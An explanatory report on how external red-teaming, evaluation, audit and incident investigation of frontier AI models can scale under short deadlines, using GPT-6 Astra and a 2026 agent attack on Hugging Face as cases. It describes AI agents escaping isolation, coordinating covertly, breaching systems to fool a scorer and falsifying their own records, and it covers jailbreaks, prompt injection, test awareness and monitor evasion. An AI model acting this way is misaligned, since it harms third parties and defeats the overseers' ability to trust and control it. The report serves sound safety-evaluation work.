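# Scaling External AI Red-Teaming and Audit Capacity on Short Notice

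## External red-teaming, evaluation and audit

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release and, increasingly, while their own staff use them. Non-profit research groups, specialist firms and government institutes do part of this testing. They try to make the models fail, measure what the models can do and check the safeguards around them. Sometimes they also examine how the company runs its safety work. Outside testers give developers extra expertise and give others more reason to trust the results, since a company has a commercial reason to rate its own model favourably.

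Careful external testing takes weeks. When a developer is alarmed by a model or close to launching it, external evaluators may have only days, and there are few of them. A surge is a sudden rise in demand that existing evaluators cannot meet at their normal pace. How far external testing can expand in a surge depends first on the kind of testing needed.

### Four kinds of test on one model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a good example because OpenAI published so much about its testing. The main source is the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and their results.

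A **capability evaluation** tests what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or helping with laboratory work. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments from the non-profit SecureBio. The 36 human virologists recruited by SecureBio averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI used 31% as the benchmark for a strong expert. Astra scored 55.78%, but it refused some questions it may have been able to answer, so OpenAI also calculated an upper figure of 63.11% by counting refusals as correct. Elicitation, which uses prompts, tools and settings to draw out a model's full ability, also helps keep a test from understating it. OpenAI still treats its capability results as a lower bound.

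**Red-teaming** means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave, to find weaknesses before others do. OpenAI tested Astra against adaptive attackers that could read its answers and change tactics over several turns. If the attackers had 20 attempts, for example, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Red-teaming usually ends with a set of attacks that work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team reports for rarely comparing the harmful output with what a motivated person could have done using an ordinary web search. An attack that gets Astra to answer a forbidden virology question proves that the refusal can fail, but a capability evaluation is needed to measure how much the answer would help anyone.

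**Safeguard testing** asks whether the protections around a model stop harmful use. The security firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks against Astra with its safeguards on. Each attack was an instruction, such as an order to steal data, planted in material that an AI agent reads while it works. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, against 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan had collected the attacks in its red-teaming arenas earlier in the year, and the safeguard test used them to produce a success rate that people can compare across models. The field uses these terms more loosely; for example, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "red-teaming" to mean stress-testing safeguards.

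An **audit** is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard or its own commitments. OpenAI states that it monitors all of Astra's tool-using work inside the company and that it paused workloads that did not meet its new safeguards. Testers cannot confirm this by prompting Astra. An auditor would ask for the list of workloads, the monitoring logs and the records of the pauses, and look for any job that ran unmonitored.

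In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also require "deep, secure access to non-public information". In their view, full auditing of leading AI companies by this standard did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They did count an outside group's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

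Red-teaming, evaluation and audit share a vocabulary but require different skills. Buck Shlegeris, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, separates generating facts, through capability tests and red-teaming, from analyzing existing evidence, and doubts that one organization should necessarily do both. Brundage and colleagues would include both in an audit. Shlegeris's distinction is more useful for staffing a surge, because a virologist available for a week would be little help in tracing a company's monitoring logs.

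### What "external" requires

SecureBio supplied Astra's virology questions, but OpenAI ran them, so the evaluation was internal. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or audits its practices. Independence is a stricter standard. A group of evaluation organizations set out minimum terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, no payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control. The Forum wrote the terms for evaluators who work inside companies, but they also work well for judging the independence of other evaluators.

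OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and never ties payment to results, so a paid contractor meets the financial criterion for independence. But the contract excerpts that OpenAI published require assessors to get written approval before they publish. OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and it may well work that way in practice, but contractors who need the client's approval to publish still lack editorial control.

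Some contractors are even less independent because they help run the developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, lists this kind of help as "supplementation" in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It adds labor when the developer is busy, but the developer still draws the conclusions.

An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's, may not be the hardest case, although it looks like it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one person from the non-profit METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Who employed that person and who edited the report matter more than where the person worked. Accenture is a more doubtful case. Anthropic announced the consulting firm as an embedded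 evaluator in September 2026, and according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to companies. That looks like the kind of tie the Forum wants to exclude.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rivals, have also tested each other's models. A rival laboratory has computing power and staff that few non-profits can match. It is external but not independent, because it gains if its competitor looks bad or if both sides quietly agree to be gentle. Its findings can still be valuable, since a failure that others can reproduce is real regardless of who found it, but a clean result deserves more suspicion.

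A government institute has no product to sell, but Brundage and colleagues ask for freedom from political as well as commercial influence, and most institutes test unreleased models only with the developer's consent. Governments also delegate evaluation to private companies, which may have commercial ties. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that in February 2025 the US institute authorized its first private evaluator, Scale AI, whose main business is selling training data for AI.

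### The suppliers, and how few they are

Six names come up again and again:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, and reviews developers' risk assessments.
- Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that nobody gave them.
- SecureBio, also a non-profit, evaluates what models can do in biology.
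- Gray Swan builds automated red-teaming tools and measures how well AI systems resist attack.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests leading models, often before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, does similar work for the American government.

Other organizations include Irregular, which works on cybersecurity, and Redwood Research, which works on the loss of human control over AI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide. Most of them specialize, so far fewer could take on a given question next week. They also recruit from the same pool as the companies they test. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR must compete with the leading laboratories for the people it needs.

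*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), quantifies the shortage. The researchers traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that carried it out and that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so average just over two per system card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from the developers they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

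The method relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, which is often incomplete. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them. The method also misses work that no system card cites. Another ICML paper, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias and privacy, alongside 186 of the developers' own release reports. A count of citations doesn't measure depth either, since a four-day test and a three-week test each count once. System cards also omit requests that evaluators turned down for lack of staff, though the number of those requests would be the most useful figure for judging a surge.

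### Four kinds of urgent period

**A release date** is the most predictable, because the developer knows roughly when it wants to launch. Outsiders get an evaluation window, the working days between their first usable access and the date their findings are due. NPR found in SecureBio's disclosure that SecureBio had agreed to five business days for Astra, cut the scope of its assessment to fit, and then received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, states that 20 or more business days are often needed. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. For a launch, evaluators need capability evaluations and safeguard tests that are ready to run, and the model may still be changing while they test it. Brundage and colleagues report that mid-test updates invalidated earlier results.

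**A capability alarm** occurs when a developer's own results suggest that a model has crossed a danger threshold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might reach what it calls the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The developer then needs outsiders to check whether the results are right and whether the planned protections will hold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outsiders repeat the tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. That is a smaller job than a full evaluation, but few people can do it, and the model may be too dangerous to send to their offices. A false alarm would stall the developer's work, and a false all-clear could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

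**An incident** requires investigators who can start without notice, read logs and interview staff. A ready-made set of test questions is of little use. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the models had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

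In **a release without advance access**, outsiders get the model at the same time as everyone else. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek is an example, and Shlegeris classes it as fact-finding that needed no confidential company information. Evaluators can start at once because they have no contract to negotiate, and they need nobody's approval for the report, but they get no documentation or help from the developer. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it whatever the evaluators find. The urgent task is then to tell governments, customers and network defenders what they are facing, and somebody other than the developer has to pay for that work.

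### Capacity is output

The number of trustworthy evaluations completed per month is a better measure of external testing capacity than the number of evaluators. Suppose an organization has 12 experienced evaluators, and a full evaluation takes three of them 20 working days. In a month with 20 working days, the organization can complete four evaluations. If it hires 12 newcomers and the experienced staff spend a quarter of their time training them, capacity falls to three evaluations per month until the newcomers can work unaided, even though headcount has doubled.

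UK AISI completed four evaluations relevant to how easily Astra could evade monitoring, but in the limited time available it could not complete those that tested the model as an agent. OpenAI published the institute's caveat that it had not directly tested whether Astra successfully evades monitors. A company relying on those monitors would want to know this, and the four completed evaluations, which were narrower, do not establish it.

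Whether a test result is trustworthy depends on the claim it is used to support. If a model gives no harmful answer in 300 independent trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives this kind of limit formally and applies it to eight sets of tests. The tests are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A week of testing can therefore increase the capacity to check some claims but not others.

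Short windows distort the count most. If every developer gave the 12 evaluators four days instead of 20, teams of three could produce 20 reports a month, up from four. Each report would rest on 12 person-days of work when a full evaluation needs 60, so the teams could not complete any full evaluations.

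## What can be tested in days instead of weeks

When an evaluation is cut from 20 days to four, extra staff can share only some of the work. The rest has to wait for the developer, for a computer to finish or for an earlier step, however many people are on the team.

### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation usually has eight steps: access, set-up, elicitation, test runs, debugging, analysis, the developer's review and the report. The steps overlap in practice, and a team that finds a fault late may have to start over.

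SecureBio asks the developer for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. SecureBio had two checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026 (six weekdays), and OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the test. Having more evaluators would not have given SecureBio earlier access to the checkpoints.

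Set-up means connecting the model to the test tasks through a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. More engineers can speed this up by connecting different sets of tests at the same time, but only the developer can repair a fault on its own side. OpenAI reported that when UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. An evaluator who needed those summaries would have had to wait for a fix.

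More people can also try more prompts during elicitation, but every prompt can fail if the model refuses the task. GPT-5.5 refused so many of SecureBio's protein-design tasks that the remaining answers supported few conclusions. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also had a "railfree" version without trained refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that version set a record on designing genetic sequences that evade DNA suppliers' screening tools. The launch version refused the task. Access to the railfree version probably helped elicitation more than any number of extra prompt-writers could have.

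Tests made up of short questions are easy to split up and run in parallel. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests on GPT-5.5 at least ten times, which takes computing capacity more than staff. Long tasks are harder to divide. OpenAI's own experts set Astra to break into a widely used browser without human guidance, and it succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the security protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Extra staff would not have made Astra work faster during those 41 hours, though checking the browser beforehand might have saved many of them. If the deadline had fallen at hour 30, the result would have applied only to the less protected copy.

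Debugging a test often reveals unexpected faults like this. One OpenAI test gave models five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without saying how many would. Some interim checkpoints inferred from the name of a software variable that only one would. OpenAI discovered this by reading the transcripts and decided to retire the test, partly for that reason. Having more people read transcripts helps find such faults sooner, but the affected runs still have to start again.

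Analysis is harder to divide among people than reading. SecureBio can split transcripts among ten readers, but someone has to draw conclusions from all of them. Astra's answer was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on its DNA-screening task. However, SecureBio's experts doubted that the method was efficient or reliable enough to work in practice, and left the question open.

Even OpenAI, which has far more staff than any outside evaluator, was still correcting numbers after its deadline. Fortune (2026) compared versions of the Astra announcement and found that a score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% on the afternoon of the release, and to 83% by the next day. OpenAI told Fortune that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. Nineteen days after the release, it also corrected Astra's results on a health test because of a misconfiguration.

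The developer's review depends on the developer's staff. Before publication, SecureBio sends its report to the developer, which can point out confidential business information but may not remove unfavourable results. Evaluators can start writing while tests are running. The public report can follow the release if necessary, but the developer needs the findings beforehand if they are to affect the decision to release.

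SecureBio's six weekdays with GPT-5.5 suggest that a short window has room for ready-made tests but limits the open-ended search for weaknesses. SecureBio ran four knowledge tests, 542 prompts that check what a model refuses, and two sets of tasks in which the model works as an agent. Three scientists with PhDs also questioned the model by hand for about 22 hours in total, or roughly one working day each. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the refusals.

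### Astra from alarm to release

OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after its models broke into Hugging Face. On the night of August 6, 2026, it concluded from new test results that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the model's weights. OpenAI also promised that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

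According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer and restarted a big one on August 28. On September 1 it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model to a limited set of organizations, with wider access planned over the following days.

There were 18 working days between the announcement of the alarm and the release. Even an evaluator who had received Astra on the first Monday would have had fewer than the 20 working days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. The outside testers whose testing time is public had far less time.

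| Outside tester | Time stated | Subject | Result or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | 4 business days | Biology: knowledge, agent tasks, refusals | Reduced scope |
| Apollo Research | 3 days, 2 of them with the model's reasoning visible | Deception and sabotage | Few failures, weak evidence |
| UK AISI | "Limited", no figure | Unauthorized attacks, sabotage, ability to evade monitors | Agent tests of monitoring not completed |
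| Irregular | None | Hacking | 86 of 226 real-system challenges solved |
| Gray Swan | None | Malicious instructions planted in material the model reads | 8.5% success rate for attackers with 15 attempts |
| Four private red-teaming firms | None | Jailbreaks | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

OpenAI's system card gives no dates for these tests, so outsiders cannot tell which results OpenAI had when it settled on the Critical finding and which arrived too late to change much.

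SecureBio's case is the best documented. NPR reported that it had four business days, one fewer than agreed, spread over six calendar days. NPR's account does not list what SecureBio cut to fit that window, but its earlier work on GPT-5.6 Sol offers some clues. SecureBio gave Sol a test of practical molecular biology that does not appear in OpenAI's summary of the Astra results. It also reported that Sol recovered 82% of the original performance when asked to rebuild published biological AI tools. Sol's figure was 69% in the six-task comparison with Astra, so SecureBio may have used a smaller set of tasks there. Neither clue is conclusive, because a summary can leave out tests that SecureBio ran.

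Safeguard testing grew between Sol and Astra. SecureBio checked Sol's safeguards only after its limited release, but OpenAI could publish results for Astra's safeguards on release day. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and answered 95.3% of harmless requests.

Testers can still find serious failures in a short window, though ruling them out takes much longer. UK AISI built a new test for Astra, based on recent cases of models attacking real open-source software. The test gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise and used other AI models to simulate the outside world. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. UK AISI was still investigating whether Astra behaved this way because it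 suspected a simulation, but it did not need 20 days to learn that the behaviour could occur.

### Six hours to a universal jailbreak

When UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole class of requests it should refuse. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its outside red-teamers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but UK AISI could not properly test that version.

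Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on, while accepting that the new safeguards might well be sound. Both points seem right, and an independent check would probably have taken little effort.

Replaying the old attack would have taken little time, but it would only have shown that OpenAI had blocked that attack, so UK AISI would also have needed to search for a new one. Suppose that its experts needed six hours on average to find a jailbreak before the fix, and that the fix achieved nothing. A second six-hour search would still fail by chance 37% of the time, and an 18-hour search 5% of the time. Eighteen expert-hours is a little over a day's work for two people. UK AISI could not confirm that GPT-5.5 had become harder to break. Eighteen hours without a jailbreak would have established that, though not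 that the model was safe.

### What "nothing found" means

The 37% comes from a simple model, which assumes that experts find a given flaw at a constant rate *r* per hour of work. In a very short time *t*, the chance of finding it is *rt* and the chance of missing it is 1 − *rt*. Multiplying the chances of missing it in each short stretch over *T* hours gives e^(−*rT*), where e is about 2.718.

If an expert needs 40 hours on average to find a flaw, then *r* = 1/40. Two experts working eight-hour days put in 64 hours over four days and miss the flaw with probability e^(−1.6), or about 20%. Over 20 days they put in 320 hours, and that probability drops to e^(−8), or about 0.03%.

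If four days of testing find nothing, the chance that the model still has such a flaw also depends on how likely the flaw was to begin with, so a developer would be wrong to take the result as 80% confidence that there is none. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type. If the chance that the model had this 40-hour flaw was 90% before the test, it is still about 65% after four clean days and about 0.3% after 20.

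Harder flaws can be missed in long tests too. If an expert needs 400 hours on average to find a flaw, the two-person team misses it 85% of the time in four days and 45% of the time in 20. If two people search for four days and find nothing, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only flaws that would take them an average of about 21 hours of work or less to find. After 20 days, that limit rises to about 107 hours.

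The same logic applies to tests made up of separate trials. A model that fails each trial with probability *p* passes all *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, 3/*n* is the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. In Apollo's test, Astra had to label data in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of 20,000 control runs, where the prompt explained that false data would cause harm. The true rate in the control runs could therefore still be as high as about 0.015%, or one in 6,700.

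Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category of Irregular's main test, but with so few trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 35%. That limit comes from the exact formula, because the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for seven trials. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its security protections in place.

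OpenAI's own experts did see such attacks. They gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and let it work for up to 29 hours at a stretch. It broke into the public version of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system. The targets and settings differed from Irregular's, so neither result is wrong. But a developer with only Irregular's clean result on hardened targets might have placed Astra below the Critical threshold.

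### Where the calculations break down

In real searches, the rate at which testers find flaws changes over time. They find little on the first day, while they are learning how the model and its safeguards behave. Later they run out of good ideas, and the remaining flaws are harder to find. If a flaw is equally likely to be the 40-hour kind or the 400-hour kind, two experts miss it 53% of the time in four days and 22% of the time in 20 days. The longer window is still much better, but the 0.03% miss rate for 20 days applies only if the flaw is known to be the 40-hour kind.

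The rate also depends on access and experience. The four private firms that looked for jailbreaks in Astra had worked with OpenAI on earlier models, and OpenAI showed them which layer of its safeguards had blocked each attempt. Both should have made them faster. But OpenAI did not publish how many hours they worked, and without that number, *T*, nobody can calculate what their clean result rules out. OpenAI did report that one part of its own automated red-teaming used at least 200,000 GPU-hours. Those searches found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then took steps to block.

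UK AISI's six-hour success is just as hard to turn into a rate. One success after six hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average search time from about 1.6 to 240 hours. The length of the 18-hour retest described above was based on a true average of six hours. UK AISI may have been lucky, and if the true average is higher, the retest would have had to be longer.

The weak point of the 3/*n* rule is its assumption that runs are independent. All of Apollo's 20,000 control runs took place in one simulated task, so they give a good estimate of Astra's behaviour in that task but very little evidence about its behaviour in others. If a tester runs ten different scenarios 2,000 times each without a failure, the sample is still only ten scenarios, and the model could fail in up to 26% of similar scenarios.

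The trials also have to resemble real use. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra said it might be in a test in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. A model that behaves well because it expects to be watched can pass any number of trials. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. METR (2026) had raised a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol: if later models misbehave much less in tests, they may just have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot settle this with ordinary pre-release testing because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a 20-day window would not provide.

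### Does doubling the team make up for halving the window?

In the simple model, adding experts makes up for having fewer days. Four experts working for two days put in the same 64 hours as two experts working for four days, and both teams miss the 40-hour flaw 20% of the time.

Suppose that set-up and writing-up take one day, whatever the size of the team. Two experts with four days then have three days left for searching, or 48 hours of work, and miss the flaw 30% of the time. Four experts with two days have one day left, or 32 hours of work, and miss it 45% of the time. Matching the pair's result in two days would take six experts. If set-up and writing-up take two days, the four experts have no time left to search.

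Doubling the team nearly makes up for halving a long window. With one fixed day, cutting a 20-day window in half reduces searching time from 19 days to nine, so the team needs slightly more than twice as many people. Doubling fails in the surges where developers are most likely to try it. It also doesn't help with a task like the 41-hour browser attack, which would take up most of a two-day window by itself.

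The one good argument for the larger team is that it is more likely to include someone who will think of the attack that works. Suppose half of all experts would find a flaw in 20 hours on average and the other half never would. Ignoring the fixed steps, two experts with four days each would miss it 36% of the time, while four experts with two days each would miss it 28% of the time. The benefit disappears if the newcomers all trained in the same place and try the same attacks first.

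Preparation can add as much search time as recruitment. In the two-day window with one fixed day, getting the harness working half a day sooner gives four experts a combined 48 hours of searching instead of 32, the same increase as hiring two more experts.

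## Outside investigation after an incident

Outside investigators have to establish what a model has already done, whereas evaluators who test a model before release can choose their tests and repeat them. The investigators' evidence is mostly logs, which the developer holds and its engineers understand best. Those engineers are usually still running their own inquiry, so the known facts can change while the outside investigators are writing them up.

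Sometimes the developer has to find the incident first. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model did and wrote, and found four cases in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

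### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

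Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to the attack the next day and disclosed the incident on July 21.

### Three visits to OpenAI

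METR and OpenAI agreed on terms for an outside investigation on July 29, and three investigators started work on OpenAI's premises that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. Greenblatt was an unlikely choice for a company seeking a gentle report, because five days before the agreement Fortune (2026) had described a public list of 13 points that he wanted explored.

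Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give preliminary answers to seven agreed questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- How far did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

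OpenAI asked for the last question, and the answer was yes. The test's developers estimate that agents cannot solve 30–40% of its tasks in the intended way, which pushed the agents towards cheating.

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free API credits, which pay for automated use of OpenAI's models. The team spent roughly $400,000 in credits. With three people on site for six days, that is about $22,000 per person per day.

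The investigation was originally planned to take two days. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more and received about 200 additional transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The full set arrived late on the last day. In the draft submitted on August 1, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, and that would have been the result if the work had ended on schedule.

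OpenAI invited the outside investigators back for August 5 and 6. This time they worked out roughly when each agent had acted, which the transcripts did not record, and checked whether their 285 or so transcripts covered the whole attack. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and tried to trace those 15 to agents in the transcripts. They traced three. OpenAI later searched harder and traced six, but with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share ran from 16% to 68%. In a larger check, OpenAI traced only 25% of about 300 messages and, allowing for some it had missed, put the share at roughly 30%, which showed that the transcripts it had selected left out most of the attack.

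On August 15 and 16, the team returned for a much fuller set of 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked with a simple search for agents that had used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and attributed six more to agents in the set. One miss in 100 means, at 95% confidence, that agents in the set wrote at least 95% of the messages.

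The fuller data changed the findings substantially. The investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small trials, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also found that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that had directed hundreds of others. All the charts and most of the analysis in the final report come from the third visit.

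They published on August 26, four weeks after the agreement. They spent much of the time between visits on drafting, waiting for data and four rounds of comments from OpenAI.

### What the investigators could not examine

METR had published its own proposal for investigations of this kind the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's terms fell well short of that proposal, which The Decoder summarizes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

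| METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | No access to the research model behind most of the attack |
| See complete transcripts | Selections at first, then a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Trace the behaviour to its causes in training | Out of scope |
| Judge the developer's planned fixes | Out of scope |
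| Take weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

METR had also said that narrower first inquiries could establish basic facts sooner, and this investigation is best read as one of those. Some of its gaps had reasonable causes. OpenAI had taken the sensible precaution of deactivating and encrypting the research model after the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. As a result, nobody could rerun the model to test an explanation of what it had done.

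The limits on scope are harder to defend. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, although its agents had been leaving each other messages since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13. The agreed questions also excluded OpenAI's conduct, so the investigators could not examine a decision made after a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on June 27. Staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

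OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context on how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators negotiated wording to mark such cuts. They state that, apart from the cuts they flag, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but the assurance comes from the investigators as well as OpenAI.

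The logs were also incomplete. Most transcripts lacked small pieces, and some agents had communicated through other channels. The agents may have been able to tamper with the evidence. By July 19 they had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to change or delete messages. They think successful tampering is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

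The three investigators also had far more text than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If the average was two million, the 1,300 transcripts held 2.6 billion tokens. At 20,000 tokens an hour, one person would need about 16,000 eight-hour days to read them all. Split among the three investigators, that is more than 20 working years each.

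The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's deceptive submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. Another agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first account might have been too harsh. The investigators caught no deliberate lies by the agents but were not confident that they would have noticed any. Using another developer's model would have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI would probably have had to share confidential transcripts with a competitor.

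These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The finding on the message board's size is fairly secure, because the investigators could count entries and trace samples. The finding on the agents' motives is less secure. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. News reports had instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Part of the evidence for the investigators' conclusion is an AI classification of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, but it also labeled 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. Their reading of many individual messages also supports the conclusion, so it is probably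 right, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

### Can a company invite an independent investigation?

Critics of the arrangement say nobody should call it independent, because a company under investigation should not control what the investigators examine or publish. That principle is hard to dispute, and it matches the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions.

Critics correctly point out that OpenAI did have such control. It chose the dates, agreed to the questions, selected the first transcripts and could cut anything that was not public, as Wijk and colleagues themselves report. But OpenAI's control over the data weakened as the work went on. Both early drafts described what was missing, and OpenAI responded each time by inviting the team back. It had already publicly announced that it would work with METR, so a report that dwelt on how little METR had seen would have been embarrassing.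 This gave the investigators some leverage, though OpenAI could still refuse.

Critics also argue that investigators have a reason to soften what they write, because OpenAI decides whether to invite METR back after future incidents. The investigators knew that their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive conclusions.

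The critics conclude that OpenAI got the credit for independent scrutiny without having to submit to it. OpenAI did cite the METR and Redwood investigation, among other published material, when Representative Greg Casar asked for the logs. Casar called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had still not released them.

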